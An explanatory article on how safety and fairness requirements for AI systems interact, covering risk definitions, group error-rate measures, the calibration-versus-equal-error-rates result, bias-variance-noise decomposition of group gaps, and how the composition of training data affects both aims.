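# Safety and fairness in the design of AI systems: where they reinforce each other and where they conflict

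## What are safety and fairness as requirements on an AI system?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems detect pedestrians for cars, screen scans for disease, score loan applicants and answer questions from the public. The people who build these systems write requirements, which state what a system must and must not do. A safety requirement limits how much harm the system does. A fairness requirement limits how unequally its errors, burdens and benefits fall on different groups, such as men and women, or older and younger patients. These requirements concern different quantities, although they are easy to confuse because anyone a system injures also belongs to some group. A change to a system can improve both, one or neither.

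### Harm, hazard and risk

The vocabulary of safety comes from branches of engineering much older than machine learning. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. It defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. The European Union's AI Act defines risk the same way (European Commission, *Article 3*).

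A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm under some conditions. The *STPA Handbook*, a manual of hazard analysis by Nancy Leveson and John Thomas (2018), gives the example of a nuclear plant. Whether a release of radioactive material kills anyone depends on the wind and the distance to the nearest city. Engineers control neither, so they treat the release as the hazard and work to prevent it. A car whose cameras have failed to detect a pedestrian is also in a hazardous state, even if the driver brakes in time.

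To turn risk into a number, one can multiply the probability of each harm by its severity and add up the products. The result is the expected harm:

H = sum of (probability of harm × severity of harm), over everyone the system affects.

The reference chapter *Definitions and Terminology* traces this idea to a paper that the mathematician Abraham de Moivre gave to the Royal Society in 1711. A safety requirement sets a ceiling on H, which is rarely zero. ISO/IEC define safety as freedom from risk "which is not tolerable", and what people tolerate varies a good deal. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) points out that the public accepts hundreds of thousands of deaths a year in motor vehicles but only tens in commercial aircraft. Expected harm can be computed only where the probabilities are known, so the paper's definition of safety also includes reducing uncertainty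 about harms that nobody has foreseen.

A system can do its job without being safe or fair. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, objects that AI developers often equate safety with a system meeting its intent, and contrasts two requirements on a self-driving car. The functional requirement is that the car must take the proper lane before a turn, which it could do perfectly while still hurting people. The safety requirement is that the car must not cross a lane boundary if that would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to brake, accelerate or swerve harder than a stated limit.

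How much of fairness falls within safety depends on what counts as harm. Under ISO/IEC's definition, a wrongly refused loan is not a harm, because it damages neither health nor property. The *STPA Handbook* starts from "losses", which can involve anything the system's stakeholders value, so they can include discrimination. Khlaaf gives the example of a hazard in which a language model's output encodes bias that disproportionately harms or benefits different groups. She rates its severity "critical" and puts its likelihood between one in a thousand and one in ten. *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* (2026) looks for "fairness-related hazard conditions" in work that people and AI systems share. Some questions of fairness, however, concern inequalities that hurt nobody and are too mild for any safety engineer to record. For example, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016),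 in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, ask whether an advertising platform is as likely to show a football advertisement to an interested woman as to an equally interested man.

### Two kinds of error, and ways to compare groups

A system that sorts people into two classes can go wrong in two ways. A false positive is a case wrongly flagged, such as a harmless person detained. A false negative, or miss, is a case wrongly passed over, such as an undetected pedestrian. Write FP and FN for the numbers of these errors, and TP and TN for the numbers of people whom the system correctly flags and correctly passes over. Then:

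- The false positive rate, FPR, is FP / (FP + TN), the share of people without the property whom the system flags. If it flags 50 of 1,000 healthy patients, the rate is 5%.
- The miss rate, FNR, is FN / (FN + TP), the share of real cases that it passes over. If it overlooks 10 of 100 ill patients, the rate is 10%.
- The true positive rate, TPR, is 1 − FNR, here 90%.
- The base rate, p, is the share of a group that truly has the property. With 100 ill patients among 1,100, it is about 9%.

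False negatives and false positives are seldom equally serious. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017), a study of tools that predict whether a defendant will reoffend, cites estimates that a false negative is from 2.6 to more than 15 times as serious as a false positive. A safety analyst therefore weights each kind of error by its severity before adding them up.

Fairness requirements use the same error counts, split by group. *A Gray Literature Study on Fairness Requirements in AI-enabled Software Engineering* (2025) defines these requirements as "explicit, context-dependent, and verifiable statements" about equitable treatment, and a statistic is the usual way to make them verifiable. Group fairness requires some statistic of a system's behaviour to be equal, or nearly equal, across groups. Researchers disagree about which statistic to use. The table gives the main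 candidates for two groups, A and B, using a medical screening tool as an example.

| Measure | Formula | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Statistical parity | (TP + FP) / everyone in the group is equal in A and B | The tool flags 12% of women and 12% of men, however common the disease is in each |
| Equalised odds | FPR and TPR are both equal in A and B | It flags 5% of healthy people and 90% of ill people in both groups |
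| Predictive equality | FPR is equal in A and B | It flags 5% of healthy women and 5% of healthy men; its miss rates may differ |
| Calibration | P(ill, given score s) is equal in A and B, for every s | Of people who score "30%", 30 in 100 turn out to be ill in both groups |
| Worst-group error | The larger of the error rates in A and B | Miss rates of 2% and 20% give a worst-group miss rate of 20% |

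*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced equalised odds to address problems with statistical parity. If a disease is more common among men, a tool that diagnoses everyone correctly flags a larger share of men and so violates statistical parity. It satisfies equalised odds, as any perfect predictor does. A lender can satisfy statistical parity by approving the same percentage of applicants in each group, even if it approves good applicants in one and bad ones in the other. Chouldechova also sets aside statistical parity for predicting reoffending, but accepts that it suits hiring and admissions, where the law may favour equal proportions.

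Worst-group error is the exception in the table. Like safety measures, it is a level of error, but within a single group. A designer cannot lower it merely by making the system perform worse for everyone else.

### Four systems

Suppose that a system should detect a dangerous condition that puts 1,000 people at risk, 900 in group A and 100 in group B. Every miss does the same harm, and false positives do none. Four designs are available.

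| System | Miss rate in A | Miss rate in B | People missed (A + B) | Gap between groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 2% | 20% | 18 + 20 = 38 | 18 points |
| Z | 2% | 5% | 18 + 5 = 23 | 3 points |
| Y | 4% | 4% | 36 + 4 = 40 | none |
| W | 20% | 20% | 180 + 20 = 200 | none |

Safety concerns the "People missed" column, and fairness concerns the last column. Moving from X to Z improves both, because the system finds 15 more people, all in group B, and nobody is worse off. Moving from X to Y closes the gap completely but leaves two more people undetected overall, with 18 more in group A and 16 fewer in group B. Moving from X to W also closes the gap completely, but the result is much worse, because group B gains nothing and 162 more people in group A go undetected. This is an extreme case of what philosophers call levelling down.

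W is less far-fetched than it looks. Hardt and colleagues note that a system which ignores its input and gives everyone the same answer trivially satisfies equalised odds. For example, a detector that never detects anything has a miss rate of 100% in every group. Requiring equal error rates limits the differences between groups but not how high the rates are. Counting total misses has the opposite problem, because a total of 38 is the same however the misses are divided among groups.

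A designer can state both requirements as limits. For example, the system may miss at most 30 of the 1,000, and the miss rates may differ by at most 5 percentage points. Z then passes both tests, X fails both, and Y and W pass on fairness but fail on safety. The fairness results depend on whether the limit is a difference or a ratio. Varshney and Alemzadeh propose a ratio, under which the risk of harm for members of a protected group should be at most 5/4 of the risk for others. They adapt this figure from the "four-fifths rule" used in studies of disparate impact. Z, the safest of the four systems, breaks this rule because a member of group B runs two and a half times the risk of a member of group A. W satisfies the rule, although it is the most dangerous system.

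(Their formula, as printed, has a wrinkle. It divides the total harm in one group by the total harm in the other, without adjusting for the size of the groups. For X that gives 20/18, or about 1.1, and X passes, although each person in B is ten times as likely to be missed. Their accompanying text speaks of the risk for members of a group, so the rate per person must be what they mean.)

Ranking the systems by worst-group error gives yet another order, with Y first at 4%, ahead of Z at 5%, even though Y misses 17 more people than Z.

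### What can change the verdict

A change in base rates alone can reverse which of X and Y is safer. Suppose the 1,000 cases come from 9,000 people in A and 1,000 in B, and one person in ten has the condition in each group. If the base rate in B were 15% instead, B would have 150 cases. X would then miss 18 + 30 = 48 people and Y would miss 36 + 6 = 42, so Y would be safer as well as fairer.

Severity can also change which system is safer. A miss may do more damage to people in B if, for example, they have less access to a second test. If a miss in A has a weight of 1 and a miss in B has a weight of s, the expected harm is 18 + 20s for X and 36 + 4s for Y. Y is therefore safer when s is above 1.125, meaning that a miss in B is more than 12.5% worse than a miss in A. Severity also affects fairness, because when it differs between groups, equal miss rates no longer mean equal expected harm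 per person, so Y is not perfectly equal either.

False positives also raise the question of whose harm to count. *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) gives the example of a loan. The applicant wants approval whatever the chance of default, the lender wants to approve only those likely to repay, and society wants equitable treatment for protected groups. The usual loss function in machine learning (the quantity that training minimises) matches the lender's view, so a system that looks safe on that function may leave out the applicants' losses. *Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) accordingly lists the harm done by misclassification and the difference in base rates among the facts to settle before choosing a fairness measure.

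Whether a system shows a gap also depends on the choice of groups. Y misses 36 people in group A. If 90 of the 900 are over 75, and 18 of the 36 misses fall on them, the miss rate is 20% for the older people in A and about 2% for the rest. A system with no gap between A and B then has a large one by age. Safety engineers also divide people into groups, though usually by vulnerability and less often by race or sex. ISO/IEC define a "vulnerable consumer" by age, literacy, physical or mental condition, or lack of access to safety information, and they tell authors of standards to estimate risk for the affected user group. *Definitions and Terminology* similarly allows the risk from a plant to mean the risk to people living within ten miles of it. Finer groups can reveal more, but they contain fewer people, which makes their miss rates less certain. Five misses in a test on 100 people are compatible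 with a true miss rate from about 2% to 11%.

### Calibration against equal error rates

Some fairness measures cannot be satisfied together, however safe the system is. The best-known case is COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 ProPublica reported that, among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. The tool's defenders replied that a given score meant the same chance of reoffending in both groups, and both claims were correct.

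Chouldechova's explanation needs only the error counts. Let PPV be the share of flagged people who truly have the property. In a group of N people, the system correctly flags p(1 − FNR)N of them. For each of these it wrongly flags (1 − PPV)/PPV others. Dividing the wrongly flagged by the (1 − p)N people who lack the property gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups share the same PPV and the same miss rate but differ in p, their false positive rates have to differ. In the data Chouldechova analysed from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. If both groups had, for illustration, a PPV of 60% and a miss rate of 40%, the false positive rate would be 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants.

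For a yes-or-no prediction, calibration implies equal PPV, so the equation applies directly. Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for graded scores. In place of equal error rates, they required balance, meaning that people with the same true outcome receive the same average score in each group. Calibration and this balance can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. Even a system that almost satisfies all the conditions must predict almost perfectly or serve groups with almost equal base rates.

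## When does reducing errors also narrow the gap between groups?

A system that makes no errors has no gap in error rates between groups. Real systems are far from error-free, and as their errors fall, the gap can shrink, stay the same or grow, depending on why each group's errors occur. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, separated the causes with a standard statistical tool.

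### Noise, bias and variance

Imagine that the developer of a screening tool could collect training data many times over, drawing a new random sample of patients each time, and train a new model on each sample. The models would disagree about some patients. For each patient, Chen and colleagues compare three predictions:

- The optimal prediction is the best that anyone could make from the recorded features, such as age and blood pressure. It is still sometimes wrong, because patients with identical records can turn out differently. Its error is the *noise*.
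- The main prediction is the majority vote of all the imagined models. Its departure from the optimal prediction is the *bias*. (This is the statistical sense of the word and has nothing to do with prejudice.)
- The prediction of any single model may differ from the majority vote. How often it does so is the *variance*.

Averaging these over the members of a group gives the group's error, and subtracting one group's error from the other's gives the gap:

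error in A = N_A + B_A + V_A

gap = | (N_A − N_B) + (B_A − B_B) + (V_A − V_B) |

The formula holds for miss rates, false positive rates, overall error rates and squared errors. For yes-or-no predictions, its terms are weighted. For example, variance has a negative weight wherever the majority vote differs from the optimal prediction, because any model that differs from the majority there matches the optimal prediction.

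These differences can cancel when they have opposite signs. If group A's error includes three points more variance and group B's includes three points more noise, there is no gap. Collecting more data removes the variance but leaves the noise, so B's error ends up three points higher than A's.

Variance, bias and noise each have a different remedy. More training examples reduce variance. A more flexible model reduces bias, although its predictions usually vary more from one training sample to another. Only new features reduce noise. Chen and colleagues proved that if noise differs between groups, a model can equalise their errors only by using new features or by adding bias or variance to at least one group's predictions.

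The table applies this to the last section's 1,000 people at risk, 900 in group A and 100 in group B. The numbers are invented, on the assumption that four times as many examples halve the variance. Each miss rate is the sum of noise, bias and variance, in that order.

| Change to the system | Miss rate in A | Miss rate in B | People missed | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3 + 1 + 4 = 8% | 6 + 4 + 6 = 16% | 72 + 16 = 88 | 8 points |
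| Four times the examples | 3 + 1 + 2 = 6% | 6 + 4 + 3 = 13% | 54 + 13 = 67 | 7 points |
| More flexible model | 3 + 0 + 5 = 8% | 6 + 1 + 7 = 14% | 72 + 14 = 86 | 6 points |
| New feature, informative about A | 1 + 1 + 4 = 6% | 6 + 4 + 6 = 16% | 54 + 16 = 70 | 10 points |
| New feature, informative about B | 3 + 1 + 4 = 8% | 2 + 4 + 6 = 12% | 72 + 12 = 84 | 4 points |

None of these changes makes either group worse off. The feature that is informative about A prevents 18 misses but widens the gap, while the feature that is informative about B prevents only four but halves the gap. A developer who can add only one feature and ranks them by total misses will choose the one for A.

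*Fairness for AUC via Feature Augmentation* (Fong, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes an extreme case in which features chosen for overall accuracy predict perfectly for the majority but are useless for the minority. The paper proposes acquiring, in each round, the feature that most improves predictions for whichever group currently has the worse predictions. On data about reoffending and hospital readmission, this produced smaller gaps between groups than choosing features for overall performance, with a fairly small loss in overall performance.

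### Estimating the parts from learning curves

Developers cannot observe noise, bias or variance directly. They can estimate variance by retraining on resampled data, but noise and bias are hard to tell apart. As a rule of thumb for quick audits, *FairTree* (2026) attributes a gap to bias if the groups differ at least 1.5 times as much in bias as in variance, and to variance if the reverse is true.

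Chen and colleagues instead fitted a learning curve for each group, which relates its error to the number of training examples, n:

error(n) = α n^(−β) + δ

The first term shrinks as the amount of data grows. The constant δ is the error that would remain even with unlimited data, and it consists of noise and any model bias that more data cannot remove. If δ is the same in both groups, more data will eventually close the gap.

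One test used census records of 32,561 American adults to train a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. The model missed 38.8% of high-earning men and 44.8% of high-earning women, and its false positive rates were 11.1% for men and 3.3% for women. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 training examples cut the gap in miss rates by 40%. The fitted curves predict that, even with unlimited data, gaps of about 4 points in miss rates and 8 points in false positive rates would remain. The false positive gap was already about 8 points, so more records of the same kind would not narrow it.

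The researchers then looked for groups whose features gave the model too little information. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women but only 15.7% of high-earning men. In other occupations, it missed 54.3% of high-earning women and 46.1% of high-earning men. A finer breakdown of managerial jobs might help, though the researchers did not test one. The extrapolated limits are also uncertain. The limit for women's miss rate has a margin of error of 6.4 points, which is larger than the gap between the women's and men's limits. In the researchers' own simulation, the limits were hard to recover from samples of practical size.

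For another dataset the curves pointed the other way. Predictions of star ratings from 13,244 book reviews had a mean squared error of 0.358 for female authors and 0.224 for male authors, but the fitted limits were 0.0013 and 0.0011. Taken at face value, more data would remove the whole gap. (Limits so close to zero are hard to believe for something as subjective as a star rating, but the gap depends only on their difference.)

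The smallest groups in a dataset do not always get the least accurate predictions. Chen and colleagues used the notes of 25,879 intensive-care patients in Boston to predict who would die in hospital. White patients made up 71% of the sample, but the model was most accurate for Hispanic patients, who made up 3%. It did much worse for Black patients, although the two groups died at similar rates (10.9% and 10.3%). Among cancer patients, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups. Chen and colleagues estimated that more notes would not reduce these errors, and recommended adding laboratory results and fuller medical histories.

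The gap between two groups may not shrink steadily even when both groups' errors do. Chen and colleagues give an example in which the errors are 100/n² + 1 and 50/n. These curves cross at about n = 2 and again at about n = 48, so as n increases the gap closes, reopens, closes again and then grows towards 1, while both errors keep falling.

### Data that are less informative about one group

Where δ differs because of noise, accuracy and fairness conflict, at least on the available data. In *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2020) traced the conflict to "separability", or how well the recorded features distinguish people who have a property from people who lack it.

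Their example is an exam that should identify qualified candidates. Scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and half of each group is qualified. In the privileged group, unqualified candidates score 0 on average and qualified ones score 4. In the unprivileged group the averages are 1 and 4, so the exam separates the candidates less well. The most accurate cut-off lies halfway between the averages, at 2 for the privileged group and 2.5 for the other. (The paper prints the latter as 1.5, which must be a slip.)

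With these cut-offs, the exam misses 2.3% of qualified candidates in the privileged group and 6.7% in the unprivileged group. The false positive rates are the same as the miss rates. An examiner who wants equal miss rates has two options:

- Lower the unprivileged group's cut-off to 2. Its miss rate falls to 2.3%, but its false positive rate rises to 15.9%, and its average error rises from 6.7% to 9.1%.
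- Raise the privileged group's cut-off to 2.5. Its miss rate rises to 6.7%, its false positive rate falls to 0.6%, and its average error rises from 2.3% to 3.7%.

Dutta and colleagues measure separability by Chernoff information, which bounds the lowest achievable error. For two bell curves of equal width, it is d²/8, where d is the distance between their averages in standard deviations. That gives 2 for the privileged group (d = 4) and 9/8 for the other (d = 3). Equalising the miss rates lowers accuracy for at least one group unless the two values are equal, in which case there is no trade-off because the most accurate rules already have equal miss rates on this measure. The analysis assumes unlimited data, so it does not account for variance.

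A better feature helps here too. Suppose that a second test, independent of the exam, separates qualified from unqualified candidates in the unprivileged group by one standard deviation. Separability for that group rises to 10/8, and the false positive rate needed to equalize miss rates falls from 15.9% to 12.3%. A new feature helps a group in this way if and only if it carries information about the outcome that the existing features lack for that group.

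Dutta and colleagues also argue that accuracy on biased data is the wrong target. They prove that there is always a set of "ideal" data on which the fair rule is also the most accurate. In the example's ideal data, unqualified members of the unprivileged group score 0 instead of 1. This argument is reasonable if, as they assume, the exam mismeasures people whose true abilities are equally easy to tell apart. It is less useful to a safety engineer. If the candidates are patients and the exam is a scan, the 15.9% are healthy people whom the tool sends for treatment, whatever an ideal scan would have shown.

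A smaller difference in separability between groups is not always an improvement either. *Does Privacy Always Harm Fairness?* (2026) examined the random noise that developers add to data to protect privacy. Depending on the data, this noise can widen the difference, or narrow it by levelling down, which means reducing separability faster for the better-served group.

### Variance in the standard benchmarks

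In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) examined how much of the unfairness that researchers measure is variance. They trained 101 models on resampled versions of each dataset and recorded how often two of them agreed about the same person. On the COMPAS data about reoffending, this "self-consistency" was below 0.7 for about half of the people. For nearly a quarter it was about 0.5, so the models split roughly evenly and each person's prediction depended on which model was used.

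The authors then combined the models by majority vote and made no prediction where too few models agreed. Errors fell, and in almost every task the groups' error rates were close to equal without any fairness method. On COMPAS, the gap in false positive rates between white and non-white defendants was 1.8 to 3 percentage points. They concluded that many published findings of unfairness come from testing only a few unstable models.

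Cooper and colleagues seem to have calculated their error rates by dividing errors by everyone in the group, rather than by the people who had the outcome in question. On the census data, Chen and colleagues' model missed 38.8% of high-earning men. About 30% of the men were high earners, so the misses came to 11.6% of all men, which is exactly the "false negative rate" that Cooper and colleagues give for men. If they did the same for COMPAS, the gap is larger than it looks. With the reoffending rates from the last section (51% and 39%), the false positive rates behind the 1.8-point gap rise from 12.9% and 11.1% to roughly 26% and 18%. This conversion is rough because those reoffending rates are for Black and white defendants and the method leaves some people out. The choice of denominator affects the finding that unfairness nearly vanishes, but not the finding that many individual predictions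 are arbitrary.

Removing variance can also help one group more than another. On New York mortgage applications from 2017, one version of Cooper and colleagues' method cut misses from 10.1% to 8.0% for Hispanic or Latino applicants and from 9.4% to 5.8% for everyone else, so the gap grew from 0.7 to 2.2 percentage points.

Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles*, found the same pattern in neural networks. They averaged the predictions of ten networks on 15 tasks involving photographs of faces and chest X-rays. Performance improved on every task, but the gaps between groups widened on some and narrowed on others. When the networks judged whether a person was 40 or older from a photograph of their face, accuracy rose by 2.2 points and the gap in true positive rates between men and women widened by 1.7 points. When they identified gender,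 accuracy rose by 1.4 points and the gap between age groups narrowed by 0.7 points.

Researchers proposed that averaging networks' predictions helps only where the networks disagree, so the group with more disagreement gains more. To test this, they built a dataset of clothing images in which each input for one group showed two different garments of the same type, and each input for the other showed one garment twice. The networks disagreed more about the first group, and only that group gained from averaging.

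### A test on property taxes

The largest recent test comes from property tax assessment. American counties estimate what each home is worth and tax the owner in proportion. Assessors know less about a home than its buyer does, so their estimates tend to fall too close to the local average, and owners of cheap homes pay too much. Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, compared assessments with sale prices for 26 million sales in 2,844 counties between 2018 and 2023. Assessments count as fair here if the ratio of assessed value to sale price does not fall as the price rises. By one of their measures, 98% of counties overtaxed cheaper homes relative to expensive ones.

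The authors ran two experiments, training on earlier sales and testing on the most recent year:

- In 2,059 counties they compared a model that used three features of each property with one that used up to 12 more. Accuracy and fairness both changed significantly in 908 counties, and both improved in 907 of them.
- In 1,619 counties without legal caps on assessment increases, they added neighbourhood data from the census to a model based on the county's existing assessments. Both measures changed significantly in 238 counties. Both improved in 229, and the other nine had a trade-off.

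These counts leave out every county where only one of the measures changed significantly, or neither did, which is most of them. They do show that when new information moved both measures, it nearly always moved them the same way. For one pair of measures, Smith and colleagues derived the reason:

change in fairness = ½ × (change in spread − change in squared mean bias − change in mean squared error)

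"Spread" is the variance of the predicted values across homes, not across training samples. If the mean bias stays fixed, a fall in squared error improves fairness unless the spread falls by more. The census data tended to increase the spread by lowering the estimates for cheap homes and raising them for expensive ones.

Correcting errors selectively can widen the gap between groups. Owners can appeal a property tax assessment that is too high, and in Cook County, Illinois, owners of homes in the top fifth by price appealed at four times the rate of those in the bottom fifth. Successful appeals make assessments more accurate, but they can also make the tax less fair because they mostly help owners of expensive homes.

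### When minimising average error is enough

A rule that minimises average error never levels down, meaning it never increases one group's error without reducing another's. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) gives a short proof. If another available rule were better for one group and no worse for any other, its average error would be lower, so the first rule could not have had the lowest average error.

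However, the average weights each group by its size. With 900 people at risk in A and 100 in B, cutting A's miss rate by one point means nine fewer people are missed, so minimising the average can allow B's miss rate to rise by up to nine points in return. Minimising the average is enough only if such trade-offs are rare. For that, the model must be flexible enough to treat B correctly without changing how it treats A, the features must be about equally informative for both groups, and there must be enough examples from B.

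*Group-realizable multi-group learning by minimizing empirical risk* (2026) proves that minimising average error also lowers error in every group if, for each group, some available rule makes no errors on that group. The upper bound on a group's error then falls roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of examples from that group. Without that condition, the best known bound falls only as 1/√N. Even when the condition holds, a group with a ninth as many examples as another has a bound about nine times as high. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) adds that for every learning method, there is some data on which chance in sampling alone produces a large gap between groups, even if a perfectly accurate and fair rule exists. This is a worst-case result, and the gap may be smaller on ordinary data.

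A small group is most at risk when it needs a different rule but has to share a model. In American lending, for example, the usual reading of the law forbids separate models for separate groups. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney, 2025) showed that when groups share a model and data are limited, estimation errors can raise one group's error while lowering the other's, even if the overall loss is slight. A developer can give the small group more weight than its share of the population, though this somewhat worsens average performance.

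Reweighting stops helping when the features favour one group so strongly that this group has the lower error even under the rule that is best for the other group. *Algorithm Design* (2021) proves that the rule with the smallest gap between the groups then has higher errors for both than the rule that is best for the worse-off group.

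## Does more representative training data serve both aims?

Reweighting makes each example from a small group count for more, but it doesn't add any examples. A developer can also change the data. The usual advice is to make the data more "representative", but what this requires depends on what the adviser means by the word.

### Three meanings of "representative"

Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, found that researchers use the word in several senses, often without saying which. Three of the meanings in use matter most here:

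- A sample matches the population if every group has the same share of both.
- A sample gives equal numbers if every group supplies as many examples as every other. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, note that Joy Buolamwini and Deborah Raji coined the term "user-representative sets" for such data.
- A sample covers the population if it includes every relevant part of it, such as each group under each condition, in whatever proportions.

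Suppose that 90% of a hospital's patients belong to group A and 10% to group B, and that 5% of the scans in each group come from a portable scanner, which produces blurrier images. A developer who can afford 1,000 scans might collect any of these datasets:

| Meaning | A, standard | A, portable | B, standard | B, portable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matches the population | 855 | 45 | 95 | 5 |
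| Equal numbers | 475 | 25 | 475 | 25 |
| Covers conditions (at least 100 of each) | 700 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The matching sample is best for estimating total harm, because its average error estimates the hospital's. Equal numbers make the groups easier to compare. Coverage is most useful for finding hazards, because with only five portable scans from group B, a developer could easily miss a failure that affects one such scan in ten.

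All three meanings require a list of the attributes that matter, and the combinations multiply quickly. Ten yes-or-no attributes give 1,024 combinations. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard cite a project to balance the people shown in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The project could balance only one attribute at a time, because combining attributes such as race and gender left too few pictures in each category. A further difficulty for safety certification is that nobody can demonstrate that a sample matches a population whose distribution is unknown, as *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) points out.

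### How many examples a small group needs

Matching the population sounds like the right choice for a developer who cares only about average error. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, showed that it usually is not. They extended the learning curve that Chen and colleagues used, so that a group's error depends both on its own number of examples, n_g, and on the total, n:

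error in group g = σ² / n_g^p + τ² / n^q + δ

If the budget fixes n, only the first term depends on the mix. When σ and p are the same for every group, average error is lowest if each group's share of the data is proportional to its share of the population raised to the power 1/(1 + p). This power is below 1, so small groups should make up a larger share of the data than of the population.

The table shows the effect for 1,000 training examples and 1,000 people at risk, 900 in A and 100 in B. The numbers are invented, with p = 1, σ² = 10 and the other terms set to zero.

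| Examples from A and B | Miss rate in A | Miss rate in B | People missed | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 900 and 100 | 1.1% | 10% | 10 + 10 = 20 | 8.9 points |
| 750 and 250 | 1.3% | 4% | 12 + 4 = 16 | 2.7 points |
| 500 and 500 | 2% | 2% | 18 + 2 = 20 | none |

Increasing the number of training examples from group B from 100 to 250 improves both safety and fairness. Increasing it to 500 closes the gap between the groups, but four more people go undetected than with 250. Over-representing a small group therefore serves both aims up to a point.

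In their experiments, Rolf and colleagues found that weighting helped under-represented groups, but less than a well-chosen mix of data would have. They also used a small initial sample to choose the mix for a later one. But their formula assumes that new examples of a group come from the same distribution as the old ones and that adding them benefits the group.

### Groups that gain nothing from a larger share

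In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested the second of these assumptions. They took models already trained on coloured digits, chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions or online comments, and trained them further on datasets of fixed size. In each series of 11 datasets, one group's share rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points.

A group's share of the further training data affected the model's accuracy for some groups but not others. The chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether its further training included only older patients or none, but the skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if its further training included none of them. Across the real datasets, the slope of accuracy against share ranged from 0 to 0.14, where 0.14 means that accuracy rises by 14 points as a group's share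 goes from zero to 100%.

A larger share of the training data did not reliably help groups that were rare in the original data or groups on which the model initially did badly, so the usual explanations did not predict which groups would gain.

The researchers' explanation is based on embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a neural network turns its inputs. The network's last layer draws a boundary between, for example, the embeddings of ill and healthy patients. If ill men and ill women have indistinguishable embeddings, and healthy men and women do too, a boundary learned from men also works for women. Adding women to the training data then helps the last layer no more than adding more men would. If women's embeddings lie elsewhere, a boundary learned from men may be wrong for women.

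Alloula and colleagues measured this separation by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two groups assign to any region. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. They proved that if the distance is at most ε for each true label, two last layers trained on different mixes satisfy

change in a group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy

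For groups with equal base rates, each model's accuracy on a group differs from its overall accuracy by at most ε.

In the digits example, a model had to tell even digits from odd ones, a task that depends on a digit's shape but not its colour. The distance between digits above and below five was 0.17, about twice the distance between red and green digits. Accuracy on high or low digits dropped sharply as their share of the training data fell, while accuracy on either colour hardly depended on its share.

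(The theorem is much looser than the experiment. Random splits of the digits were about as far apart as red and green, so the measured distance never gets near zero, and at that level the formula still allows a group's accuracy to change by about 17 points.)

The practical case therefore rests on correlations. In two large models for reading chest X-rays, the correlation between separation and sensitivity to a group's share of the training data was 0.60 to 0.95. Balancing the data by sex or race had little effect, but balancing by imaging procedure or camera view raised the average accuracy of the groups by two or three percentage points. These results favour covering imaging conditions before equalising demographic groups, at least for these models. However, the groups were coarse, and a model that is insensitive to the share of white and non-white patients may still be sensitive to the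 share of a particular ethnic group.

In other tasks, demographic balance helps. *FairTalking-Bench* (2026) trained detectors of deepfakes (synthetic videos of people talking) on balanced and imbalanced datasets, each with 2,371 real and 2,372 fake videos. The balanced data generally improved detection and reduced the differences between groups. But the test videos were balanced too, so the small groups counted for more in the overall score than they might in real use.

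### Data from other hospitals

Developers can rarely choose freely among examples from one population. A hospital that has used all its own records can only add records from other hospitals, whose patients, equipment and record-keeping may differ. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) studied this trade-off in *The Data Addition Dilemma*. More examples reduce variance, but examples from elsewhere can make the training data less representative of the patients the model will be used on.

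A simple version of their model shows how. Let d₁ and d₂ be the distances of two sources from the setting of use, and let the first source supply n₁ of the n examples. If distances combine linearly, then

distance of the combined data = (n₁/n) × d₁ + (1 − n₁/n) × d₂

If a dataset has 1,000 records at a distance of 0.1 from the setting of use, adding 1,000 more at a distance of 0.5 doubles its size but triples its average distance to 0.3. Real measures of distance do not combine by simple averaging, but the paper derives a weaker condition under which the distance still grows.

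They tested this on 12 hospitals in eICU, a database of American intensive-care patients, by predicting which patients would die. Their main measure was AUC, the probability that the model gives a patient who died a higher risk score than one who survived. Adding records from hospital 443 raised AUC by 0.08 at hospital 243 but lowered it by 0.01 at hospital 420.

To choose among data sources, Shen and colleagues trained a classifier to tell two hospitals' records apart and treated the hospitals as similar when the classifier did this poorly. At hospital 199, adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised AUC from 0.842 to 0.855, while adding data from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826. Differences in the hospitals' mix of age, race and sex did not significantly predict how well a model trained at one would work at another, although the share of Black patients ranged from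 1% to 53%.

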